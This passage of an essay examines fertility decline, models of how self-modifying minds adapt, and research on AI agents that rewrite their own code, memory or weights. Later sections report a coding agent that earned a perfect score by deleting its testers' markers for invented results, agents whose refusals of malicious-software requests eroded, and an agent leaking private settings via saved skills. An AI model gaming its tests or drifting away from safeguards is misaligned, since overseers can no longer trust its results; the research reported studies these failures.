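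High fertility is hard to sustain. The Hutterites, another communal Christian group, once averaged about ten children per family and now have far fewer. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 mostly developing countries and found that fertility was falling in all but two. In India it was falling in each of the 16 groups they compared, including those with the largest families. Completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent between American women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, whether or not they attended religious services.

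Parents' influence on family size is also modest. In the British upper classes studied in the nineteenth century, the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. But Vogl's *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* (2020) found, using data from 40 developing countries, that the link strengthens as fertility approaches replacement level, which pushes average fertility back up. Arenberg and colleagues say this effect has been small so far.

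A model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist combines these forces. People inherit a preference for larger or smaller families but copy their lifestyles from others. A new low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly among those whose preferences it suits. People who want many children anyway then make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility recovers. Fertility stays low only if people keep inventing new low-fertility lifestyles that appeal to those who resisted the earlier ones. A lifestyle can spread within a few years, while selection takes generations, so the recovery could take a long time.

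### The case that the misfit is exaggerated

The biologist Kevin Laland thinks evolutionary psychologists overstate how poorly people are adapted to modern life. In Scientific American's *Fast-Evolving Brains Helped Humans out of the Stone Age*, he points to hundreds of genetic changes within the past tens of thousands of years, some in genes active in the brain. He adds that people also learn, adjust and build surroundings that suit them. He argues that if humans had been adapted only to the world before farming, their population should have shrunk when they moved into towns, but it grew enormously.

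This is good evidence that human motives served reproduction well until quite recently. It is weaker evidence about the present, because tens of thousands of years are plenty of time for genes to adapt to farming, but contraception is only decades old. Contraception is also one way people have made their surroundings suit them. It lets them have sex without having children they do not want, so an environment can suit people's desires very well and still lower their fitness. By Laland's own test, populations that cannot replace themselves are a sign of misfit.

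Having fewer children might still leave parents with more surviving descendants in the long run, if they can give each child a better education and a larger inheritance. Colleran (2016) reviewed this idea in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* and found no evidence for it so far. Researchers who modelled competition between lineages had great difficulty finding conditions in which small, late-breeding families outlasted large, early-breeding ones. Collins and Page cite research that found a nearly linear relationship between people's numbers of children and grandchildren.

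Counting descendants leaves out growth in resources, which this argument also includes in fitness. A small rich family may hold more property than a large poor one for many generations. Studies of grandchildren do not measure this, so judging by fertility alone may overstate how far modern motives fall short.

### Hanson's dreamtime and cultural drift

Hanson's 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias looked beyond fertility and argued that modern people act on many kinds of mistaken beliefs and unhelpful values, and that wealth protects them from the consequences. Our ancestors sensibly used good times to win allies and a reputation that would help them through bad times. By their standards the whole modern era is a good time, so people now devote a great deal to leisure, medicine and charity. Specialists also produce music, stories and drugs far more potent than anything our ancestors had.

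Hanson thought this period had to end. If income doubled only once a century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Income growth must therefore slow, and groups that kept multiplying would bring income per person down to near subsistence. A reader objected that rulers would probably restrict reproduction once it caused them problems. Hanson had already made an exception for strong central control, so his forecast depends on both a misfit in motives and the sixth premise, that nothing halts the contest.

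Since 2024 Hanson has put more weight on culture. He says that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced famine, war and disease. Cultures with harmful customs tended to fail. Today cultures vary far less, nearly all of them survive because of peace and wealth, and people change their customs quickly and on purpose. Hanson thinks customs now drift away from what is adaptive because selection between cultures no longer corrects them, and that falling fertility is one result.

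He does not think that a recovery in births would solve the problem. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he argues that if the Amish or the Haredim (strictly observant Jews with large families) replaced everyone else, their customs would start to drift too unless they limited change or kept up more variety and selection. In *Staying Like Foragers* he nevertheless expects that our civilisation will likely give way to ones built by the descendants of such groups. He has also argued that artificial minds with human habits of cultural change would have the same flaw. If he is right, being able to change motives quickly is not enough to keep them adaptive, because without selection or deliberate aim the changes could go in any direction.

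Hanson doubts that genetic selection will reverse the fall in births soon, partly because it did not do so during the centuries of Greek and Roman decline. One possible reply, based on the Danish twins, is that fertility may have become strongly heritable only when most couples could choose their family size. Replying under Hanson's post, one of the pair behind the Collins and Page forecast wrote that anyone who expects a long cultural decline must explain how culture keeps counteracting an inherited tendency that accumulates over generations. The endless invention of new lifestyles in Kolk's model would counteract it, but nobody knows whether new lifestyles will keep appearing.

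Low fertility may also be less of a failure for a culture than for a family. Colleran lists a hypothesis that societies compete for development, resources and immigrants, and that low-fertility societies win. These societies could then spread their customs by attracting and persuading outsiders, even as their members left fewer descendants. But this can continue only while other societies have enough children to supply the newcomers, and fertility is now falling in nearly all of them.

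## How inherited learning and deliberate redesign speed up adaptation

Slow selection gives self-modifying minds an opportunity only if they can adapt faster, which is the argument's third premise. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, gave an early statement of this premise. They pointed out that human culture took perhaps fifty thousand years to send people to the Moon, a far faster pace than biological evolution's. They attributed the difference to people passing on what they have learned and innovating by conscious design, whereas genes change by random guessing.

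Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to pass on changes to their own make-up in this way. In their version, the giraffe realises that longer necks would help its offspring and engineers them. They expected humans to redesign the machines at first, mostly for commercial reasons, and the machines to take over this work as they became more intelligent. But they noted that genes act together, so the effect of changing one is hard to predict. Deliberate changes are therefore better than guesses only to the extent that the designer can foresee the result.

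They did not calculate how much faster such evolution would be. Lo and Zhao (2026) did so for a simple population in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, treating inherited learning separately from the deliberate search for improvements.

### What a misfit costs

In Lo and Zhao's model, everyone takes one of two actions, and the world is in one of two states. Seeds that sprout early or late are a simple example. In a mild spring, each early seed leaves m offspring and the late ones leave none. In a frosty spring, each late seed leaves m offspring and the early ones leave none. Every spring has the same probability p of being mild, whatever happened the year before. A lineage's inherited behaviour, f, is the share of its members that sprout early. The lineage therefore multiplies by mf in a mild spring and by m(1 − f) in a frosty one, and its growth rate is the average logarithm of these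 factors:

I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The logarithm is the right measure because numbers multiply from one generation to the next, and a single factor of zero ends the lineage.

Growth is fastest when f equals p. Suppose m is 2 and four springs in five are mild, so p is 0.8. A lineage that always sprouts early doubles in every mild spring but dies out in the first frosty one. A lineage split evenly between early and late stays the same size, because half its members leave two offspring each and the other half leave none. A lineage with 80 per cent early seeds grows by about 21 per cent per generation in the long run. Yet any single seed would have more offspring on average if it sprouted early, so a lineage whose members each maximised their own expected offspring would die out.

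Growth regret is the growth rate that a lineage loses by having some other value of f:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. The lineage's behaviour works like a bet on the weather, and the divergence between the real odds and the odds implied by the bet equals the growth the lineage loses. The loss is zero only when the two sets of odds match.

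With p at 0.8, a lineage that inherited an f of 0.5 from a time of less predictable weather loses 0.193 in log growth per generation. It ends an average generation about 18 per cent smaller than it would have been with the best behaviour. A lineage with an f of 0.75 loses only 0.007, or less than 1 per cent. Its error is a sixth as large, but its loss is less than a twenty-seventh as large. Near the optimum, growth regret rises with the square of the error, like the loss from lagging behind a moving optimum. Faster adaptation therefore helps a mind a great deal when its motives are badly out of date, but very little when they are only slightly wrong.

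### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao then change the odds permanently. Nearly everyone still behaves in the way that suited the old odds, but a small minority, the adapted lineage, happens to have the behaviour that is best under the new odds. In their numerical example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 belongs to the adapted lineage. They ask how many generations pass before the population's growth regret falls to a given fraction of its starting value.

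Under selection alone, nobody's behaviour changes, and the population adapts only as the adapted lineage outgrows the rest. Its growth advantage, Δ, equals the growth regret of the old behaviour under the new odds, which is 0.081 per generation in the example. Lo and Zhao prove that the expected wait grows in proportion to log(1/q)/Δ, where q is the adapted lineage's starting share. The wait has no upper limit, but it grows slowly as q shrinks. In the example, each tenfold reduction in q adds about 28 generations. Even if only one person in eight billion started with the right behaviour, selection would remove 99 per cent of the regret in about 310 generations, or nearly 8,000 years for humans. If nobody starts with it, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

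Under inherited learning, members of the old lineage also improve their behaviour during their lives and pass the improvement on. Each generation closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the new optimum, much as a population in the moving-optimum model closes a fraction s. The expected wait now has an upper limit independent of q, so the population adapts even if nobody started with the right behaviour. The old lineage survives by catching up, and selection between the two lineages weakens as they become more alike.

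Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, the old lineage also searches for improvements. Each generation it produces n variants of itself, and each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, between zero and a limit ρ that is lower for harder problems. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, and learning then closes a fraction λ of what remains. The agent decides how many variants to try. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories with λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, and found these average waits, in generations:

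| Growth regret remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Search with 1 variant | Search with 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 per cent | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 per cent | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Selection also reduces growth far more. By the time it has finished, nearly everybody descends from the one in 10,000 who originally had the adaptation, so the population is about a ten-thousandth of the size it would have reached if everyone had adapted immediately. By the same calculation, a lineage with inherited learning ends up about a third smaller than one that adapted immediately, and a lineage that also tests one variant per generation ends up about a seventh smaller.

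Lo and Zhao prove that search is fastest in the long run, followed by inherited learning and then selection, provided that learning is effective enough. The condition is

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In their example, learning must close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation, and it closes 10 per cent. The threshold is higher when the misfit is larger, because selection then works faster. If p rose from 0.5 to 0.8, learning would have to close more than 17.5 per cent. Below the threshold, inherited learning can take longer than selection alone to remove nearly all the regret. With λ at 0.01, removing 99 per cent of it takes 223 generations, against 145 without learning. Slow learning improves the old lineage enough to weaken selection against it, but takes a long time to close the rest of the gap. Plasticity can slow genetic evolution in the same way.

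More variants always speed up the search, but each adds less than the one before. If a single attempt can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), the gain grows without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, but it is limited if an attempt can close at most half the gap. In the example, even an unlimited number of variants would not quite double the long-run speed of one variant, and with 20 variants the search still takes about 3.7 generations to remove 99 per cent of the regret.

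If each variant uses resources, an agent trying to adapt with the fewest resources should make only a finite number. Suppose that each variant uses a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, and λ is 0.1. The best number is nine variants if one attempt can close the whole gap, five if it can close half, and three if it can close a fifth. If an attempt can close only half a per cent, the agent should not search at all. An agent that cares only about speed, and can test variants side by side, should make as many as its resources allow. Lo and Zhao compare this case to the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran in parallel to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents found the solution in about 88 hours.

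### When speed gives a lasting advantage

After a single change in conditions, adapting faster makes a lineage larger but gives it no lasting fitness advantage. In the example, a lineage that searches with one variant ends up about 30 per cent larger than one that relies on inherited learning, and the two then grow at the same rate. A lineage that never adapts loses 0.081 in log growth every generation.

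Faster adaptation gives a lasting advantage if conditions keep changing, but the benefit of each further increase in speed shrinks quickly. In the earlier moving-optimum example, a population that closed 1 per cent of its gap each generation lost about 4 per cent of its fitness. If it closed 10 per cent, it would lose only about 0.04 per cent, so instant adaptation could gain it at most 0.04 per cent. If the optimum moved ten times as fast, going from 10 per cent to instant adaptation would gain it about 4 per cent.

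### Search towards the wrong target

So far the evaluator's target has been the best behaviour, but Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with a mistaken target. Search and learning then move behaviour towards that target, while the number of offspring still depends on the real odds. Measured against the mistaken target, the lineage improves exactly as fast as it would with a correct one, and extra variants still speed this up. But more search only makes the lineage settle on the wrong behaviour sooner, and its true growth regret never disappears.

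In the seed example, where p is 0.8, a lineage whose evaluator has a target of 0.75 permanently loses 0.007 per generation. A worse target can make adaptation harmful. A lineage that started with an f of 0.6 would lose 0.092 per generation if it never changed, and 0.193 if its evaluator moved f to 0.5.

Selection can still correct the population if another lineage has the right behaviour, but it corrects small mistakes very slowly. An adapted lineage that began as one individual in 10,000 would take about 50 generations to become as common as a rival stuck at 0.5, and about 1,300 to become as common as one stuck at 0.75. If every lineage used the same faulty test, there would be no better lineage for selection to favour. Hanson has a similar worry about human cultures now that they vary so little.

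This result matters for minds with ancestral motivations. The obvious way for them to judge a new version of themselves is by how well it gets what they already want, and those wants are only stand-ins for fitness. A mind that chose among its variants by how much food, status or pleasure they obtained could improve very quickly by that measure and end up with fewer descendants. Lo and Zhao cite a similar case in software, in which a self-editing coding agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers its testers used to detect invented results.

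### When inherited learning does not pay

In Lo and Zhao's comparison of speeds, learning uses no resources. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) simulates agents that must use resources to learn. Each agent carries a string of ten bits, and the environment is another string of ten bits. An agent gathers resources in proportion to the share of its bits that match the environment's. When it has enough, it splits in two, and the new agent replaces a random member of the population.

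Darwinian agents change only through copying errors. Lamarckian agents also occasionally flip one of their own bits at random, undo the change if their income falls, and pass their current string to their offspring. Baldwinian agents learn the same way but pass on only the string they were born with. They are named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who argued in 1896 that adaptable individuals would survive and leave more offspring even if those offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

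When the environment stayed the same and learning used few resources, the Lamarckian population improved fastest. When one attempt at learning used nearly as many resources as reproducing, it improved more slowly than the Baldwinian and Darwinian populations. A second set of simulations scrambled the environment about as often as agents reproduced. Over 20 runs, the Lamarckian agents matched 67 per cent of the environment on average, the Baldwinian agents 60 per cent and the Darwinian agents 52 per cent. The Darwinian agents, which adapted only through selection on copying errors, did barely better than a random string, which would match 50 per cent.

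These figures come from separate populations in which every type had the same reproduction cost. Thomsen and Rasmussen also made the types compete directly and varied the costs, reasoning that an organism needs extra machinery to learn and still more to pass on what it learns. At equal costs, Lamarckian agents dominated in changing environments. When each step up in ability raised the reproduction cost by a fifth or more, Darwinian and Baldwinian agents won wherever the environment changed often and drastically. When both learning and its machinery had high costs, Darwinian agents dominated in changing environments, although Lamarckian agents still often won in stable or nearly stable ones. Thomsen and Rasmussen had expected the opposite pattern. Each combination of costs and conditions was apparently tested in a single run with a few hundred agents, so the broad pattern is more reliable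 than the exact boundaries.

The simulated agents also inherit a level of curiosity, the probability of trying a change at each step, and a Lamarckian agent can alter its own. In a stable environment, Lamarckian agents at first became more curious. Once their strings fitted the environment, further attempts only wasted resources, and families with no curiosity took over. Because Lamarckian agents copy their strings without errors, a population without curiosity could never adapt again. If conditions stay the same for long enough, selection for efficiency can therefore remove the ability to adapt that made a lineage successful.

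Inherited learning probably loses in wildly changing environments because what a parent learned no longer applies. Rivoire and Leibler (2013) support this explanation in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, using a mathematical model in which conditions vary and may or may not be similar from one generation to the next. They calculated how much of its developed traits a parent should pass on for its lineage to grow fastest. The answer was none when successive generations faced unrelated conditions, and also none when conditions never changed, since a fixed inheritance then works best. Between these extremes, passing on acquired traits can help. They did not count the resources that the machinery for this would use, which would narrow the range of conditions where it helps.

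Experiments with simulated robots are an exception. *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) found that robots adapted faster to a change from flat to rugged ground if they inherited what their parents had learned. Earlier simulations of simpler organisms had found no such benefit when conditions changed quickly. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) tried to reconcile these results in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*. They evolved soft-bodied virtual robots for 100 generations and gave each robot 50 attempts to learn to move.

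On rugged ground, inherited learning helped no matter how much the terrain changed between generations, presumably because a good way of walking over one set of bumps works on another. On flat ground, de Bruin and colleagues reversed the required direction of travel every generation. Robots that inherited learned movements then did worse than robots that did not, because their parents had trained to go the wrong way. When the researchers added a sensor that showed each robot the required direction, robots with inherited learning again did better than those without it, and one of the two learning methods tested went from the worst performance of all to the best. With the sensor, parents could pass on a general rule, "move towards the goal", instead of a fixed movement.

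De Bruin and colleagues conclude that inherited learning loses only when conditions change without warning and the new ones require the opposite behaviour. A self-modifying mind could try to avoid this by choosing what to pass on, as Farmer and Belin's giraffe does, but it would still need some way to predict the conditions its successors will face.

### How close to "at once"

"Almost at once" is a fair description if one attempt can remove most of the misfit, the mind has a reliable test of fitness, and its generations are short. Without these conditions, the models support only the weaker claim that self-modifying minds could adapt many times faster than selection.

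The speed of adaptation depends heavily on how much a single variant can improve. If one variant can remove all of the misfit, the best of n variants leaves on average 1/(n + 1) of it, so 99 variants would remove 99 per cent in one generation. If a variant can remove at most half of the misfit, search alone leaves at least half, however many variants there are. Changing the strength of one desire might be easier. A change that helps only when many parts of a mind change together, like the complex innovations in Worden's example, is likely to be harder.

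Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator can tell which is closest to the new optimum. In reality, somebody would have to find the optimum. If the evaluator could do so only by counting mild and frosty springs after the change, errors in its estimate would leave an average growth regret of about 1/(2T) after T springs, whatever the value of p. In Lo and Zhao's example, regret would take about 60 generations of counting to fall to 10 per cent of its starting value, and about 600 to fall to 1 per cent. The table gives 3.4 and 6.2 generations for an agent with one variant and a perfect evaluator.

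The figures for selection are also optimistic, because they assume the adapted lineage starts with exactly the right behaviour. But the comparison shows that a mind able to rewrite itself overnight might still have to wait for evidence about which changes to make. It could shorten the wait by running experiments, observing more than one event per generation, or recognising conditions it had met before.

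How many years adaptation takes depends on the length of a generation, which the model does not specify. A generation is a reproductive cycle in biology, and Lo and Zhao equate a generation of AI with one cycle of improvement. Six generations would take about 150 years for humans who could alter only their children, and perhaps days or hours for software.

In other respects the models may understate the speed of self-modification. Lo and Zhao hold the ability to learn and search constant, although a mind that improved itself might also get better at finding improvements. Thomsen and Rasmussen's agents flip bits at random, so their simulation tests the inheritance of learned changes but not deliberate design. Their environment is unusually easy to adapt to, since each correct bit helps regardless of the others. Thomsen and Rasmussen warn that a different learning method would give different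 results, and that Darwinian agents would have the advantage if the strings were very long, because copying errors can change many bits at once while a learner tries one at a time.

Neither model includes failed experiments that damage the mind, or lineages that affect one another's payoffs as Hawks and Doves do. The models also don't distinguish motives from behaviour. In the example of the seeds, f is what the members of a lineage do. Minds could move from 0.5 to 0.8 because they had come to want something new, or because they had learned which action works better and taught it to their successors while wanting the same things as before. Their growth rate would be the same either way. The models therefore support the claim that passing on improvements beats waiting for selection, but not the claim that the improvements must include new motives.

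## How far minds can be rewritten in practice

In Lo and Zhao's model, every change that a mind tries moves it towards the optimum, but a change to a real mind might not. How easily anyone can improve a real mind depends on whether it is an evolved brain, a software copy of a brain, or a program that people wrote or trained.

### Evolved brains

Doctors often fail to repair the body, and improving a healthy one should be harder still. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this worry into a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Selection has produced brains far more complex than anything engineers can build, so they treated a proposed improvement as suspect unless somebody could explain why humans had not already evolved it. They gave three kinds of explanation, which Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) illustrated with further examples in *The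 Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

One explanation is that trade-offs have changed. A weaker craving for rich food, for example, would have been harmful when food often ran short but would be useful now, so it passes the test. Passing shows only that an improvement could exist, and Bostrom and colleagues noted that heavy investment in changing people's appetites had so far achieved little. Since then, drugs such as semaglutide, which imitates a gut hormone, have become widespread and do reduce hunger.

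Another explanation is that selection could not reach the improvement, or has not had time to. The appendix easily becomes infected, and before surgery was available this often killed people young. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more often, so selection may be unable to shrink it away in small steps, even if having none would be best. A surgeon can remove it in one step. Even a change that selection can reach may spread very slowly. A gene variant that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent and is carried by one person in 10,000 needs about 9,200 generations, or some 230,000 years, to reach half the population.

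The remaining explanation is that people want different things from what selection favours. Contraceptives give people more control over their own bodies, but humans unsurprisingly never evolved an off-switch for fertility. Such changes are the easiest to justify but help the argument least, because they serve people's present wants at the expense of fitness. If people mostly edited themselves in this way, they would move further from evolutionary equilibrium.

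A direct desire for descendants passes the test because trade-offs have changed. Samuelson and Swinkels' case for separate desires is weaker now that people know much more about what leads to children. But nobody knows how to install such a desire. Bostrom and colleagues also advise caution where a trait's purpose is unclear. Stimulants can keep people awake, for example, but sleep does more than save energy, and scientists do not fully understand its other functions. The purposes of many motives may be similarly unclear. A desire for status presumably helped people find mates, allies and food, so weakening it could have effects that are hard to foresee.

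### Emulated brains

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems. Engineers in this future can make many copies of a brain, run them faster or slower and tweak them slightly, but cannot redesign them. Ems therefore remain recognisably human, with human feelings and rivalries.

Hanson's assumption is plausible for the earliest emulations, because improving a brain takes more understanding than copying it. If many genes and circuits each affect several motives, a large change to one motive could disrupt the others. But an emulation would be much easier to experiment on than a living brain. Engineers could change one copy, compare it with an unchanged copy on the same tasks, and discard the change if it did harm. They could find useful changes this way without a full theory of the brain, although the copies might be people who object to the experiments.

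The evolutionary optimality challenge also gives less reason for caution with emulations. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns, and the birth canal limits the size of the head. An emulation needs no food and does not pass through a birth canal, so some of the compromises in the brain's evolution would no longer apply.

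Hanson's limit is also less plausible because it would have to hold through a long period of research. He thought the age of ems might last only a year or two by the calendar, but he expected typical ems to think about a thousand times as fast as humans. If so, their scientists would have the equivalent of a thousand years or more to study the brain.

The argument may not require redesigning the mind. If a drug can reduce hunger in a living brain, a slight tweak might do the same in an emulation, and similar tweaks might strengthen or weaken other desires. Hanson's ems could then have quite unusual motives while still thinking like humans. Creating a desire that no human has ever had would probably be much harder than adjusting an existing one.

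### Agents that rewrite their own code

Software agents provide more direct evidence, because researchers can measure them before and after a change. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Most changes to real software can't be proven beneficial, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used tests instead.

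The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working methods. The agent studies records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its scaffold, producing a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system then picks further parents from the archive, favouring agents with high test scores and few offspring. The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents never change.

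Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, and the more promising ones attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix or extend existing Python programs, the best agents then attempt another 140. After 80 rounds of changes, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and asking another model to choose the best.

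The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, averaging about four hours per new version. This agrees with the earlier estimate that software generations could last hours. But two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always built on its latest version did worse than one with an archive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. Its agents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the Polyglot programming tests, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They also improved outside programming, going from 0 to 71 per cent correct when predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, although the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Some changes to the procedure, such as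 keeping a lasting memory of past results, also helped it improve agents for an unrelated task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The language model and the tests again stayed fixed.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how an agent diagnoses its faults. An agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its own attempt with one by an agent from another lineage, instead of studying one failure at a time. With a 35-billion-parameter open model, the share of Polyglot tasks solved rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. With a different model in the same scaffold, it was 96.9 per cent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system also solved 78.3 per cent of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench.

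Scores like these can exaggerate progress, because a system that tests many versions on the same tasks tends to keep lucky ones. If 80 versions of an agent each attempt 60 tasks, with an even chance of solving any of them, the best version will typically solve nearly two-thirds by luck alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot are consistent with some luck, since its best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used for selection but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. But most of the gain remained on the full set, and the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent.

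Other evidence is less favourable. *RRSI* (2026) describes apparent self-improvement that comes from fitting a particular benchmark, from noise or from needless complexity, and proposes restricting how strongly repeated test results shape the next changes. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison between scaffold evolution and a simpler method that spends more computation on each task. With the same computing budget, scaffold evolution did not consistently do better, and its gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

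### Agents that rewrite their own weights

A model's scaffold resembles a person's tools and work habits, while its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are closer to the brain. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights without further training. The model acted as an agent in a simulated household described in text, with tasks such as finding an object and carrying it to a lamp.

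Between stretches of work, the agent read the record of its actions and found that 1,366 of its 4,418 steps had produced no action because its replies had reached the length limit while it was still reasoning. It then looked for a pattern in its internal activity that separated these replies from concise ones, and wrote a few lines of code that changed one block of weights along that pattern. It compared the edited and unedited versions of itself 13 times on the same practice tasks. Finally, both versions attempted 256 tasks that the agent had not been able to use while developing the edit, and the edit passed. The whole process took 7.7 hours on one graphics processor.

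The agent kept only one edit over four rounds. With that edit, the share of tasks completed on thousands of new episodes rose from 41.6 to 45.2 per cent, and the share of wasted steps fell from 45.9 to 39.5 per cent. In another round, the agent withdrew a change that had improved results in its own small tests, because the improvement did not hold on the reserved tasks. Smaller models from the same family made no successful edits. The 9-billion-parameter version changed itself without testing the change, and the edit failed the final check.

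This is a small-scale example of a mind altering its own "brain". The agent removed a habit that got in the way of its assigned tasks, but it did not choose the tasks or change what counted as completing them.

### How self-updating agents lose their safeguards

A change that improves one ability can damage something that nobody is testing. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined whether this training survives when agents update themselves. They tested agents that updated their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which they carry out the parts of a task), and called the harmful changes they found misevolution.

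In one experiment on memory, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. In an experiment on workflow, a program searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. The researchers asked the agents to write harmful software before and after these changes. They then tried a simple fix, telling the agent with memory to treat its notes as references only and telling the component that chose between answers to pay attention to safety.

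| Change | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The harmless-looking new workflow produced three answers and picked the best, but the component that picked tended to favour detailed answers, and working malicious software is more detailed than a partial imitation. In the memory experiment the weights never changed, so deleting the notes should restore the refusals. Refusals are harder to restore when the weights change. In one method, a model trains itself on coding problems it has invented. Its safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one such model's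 score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level.

The change could also come suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered how customers had rated it. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its safety scores collapsed.

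Agents were also bad at judging improvements from elsewhere. When Shao and colleagues offered them 371 samples of software that looked useful but contained hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused only about 7 per cent. Telling it to check for danger raised this to 69 per cent. An agent that adopts whatever looks useful therefore risks letting somebody else change how it works.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced how one bad experience can affect an agent's later behaviour. The agents saved procedures that had worked, called skills, for later use. Each of 25 sequences had 21 tasks, alternating groups of malicious requests with groups of related harmless ones and ending with three harmless tasks. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any lasting change had to come through it. In one example, a user asked the agent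 to add an automated step to a programming project, which would send private settings to an outside address, and to save the step as standard practice. Much later, when a user asked only for the standard setup, the agent included the leak.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm reappeared in the final tasks, which were harmless in themselves. Saving skills made agents better at ordinary work in 15 combinations and increased the harm done on malicious tasks in 17, so testing only for usefulness would have missed the danger. For one agent, checking skills both when it saved them and when it used them cut the harm rate in the final tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent.

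These sequences deliberately included malicious users, so they show how easily a bad lesson persists once an agent has learned it, but provide little evidence of how often agents would encounter one. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, safeguards also weakened during ordinary work. In both cases the agents improved at what their developers measured, as in Lo and Zhao's example of a lineage that adapts quickly to a mistaken target.

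### Whether any mind has changed its motives

Agents can change their own tools, instructions, memories and methods, and the best have made large gains this way within days or weeks. Changes to their own weights have so far been smaller and less reliable. These agents have changed how they think and passed the changes on, but none has deliberately adopted a new aim because the old one no longer suited its conditions.

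The design of the experiments partly explains this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes improvement against a fixed outside standard from open-ended improvement, in which a system also changes the standard. In the experiments above, the researchers or their benchmarks set the standard. Some training methods come closer to the open-ended kind. In self-rewarding training, for example, a model scores its own answers and learns from those scores, so its scoring changes along with its answers. But the purpose is still to answer other people's questions better.

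The customer-service agent came closest to a change of motive. It began to pursue high ratings at the expense of the business it worked for, because its situation rewarded them. But nobody intended the change, including, as far as anyone can tell, the agent. It is also unclear whether the agent's underlying aims changed, since it may only have adopted a bad rule for pleasing customers. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, discuss "intent drift", a shift in an agent's priorities over successive updates. They cite studies in which narrow training changed a model's behaviour much more widely, but point out that these studies do not by themselves show drift from one update to the next. In these studies, people rather than the models chose the training.

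People who take a drug to reduce their hunger come closer to what the argument describes, because they deliberately weaken an ancestral desire that no longer suits their conditions. But they usually do it for their health or appearance, and their children do not inherit the change. Even if people or machines could make deeper changes to their motives, they might not want to.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents with higher scores are more likely to leave descendants, as a direct test would require. But the researchers set every agent's tasks, so no agent could leave more descendants by changing its goals. In a direct test, agents could also change their goals, and those changes would affect how many copies of them ran.

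## Whether a mind would change its own motives

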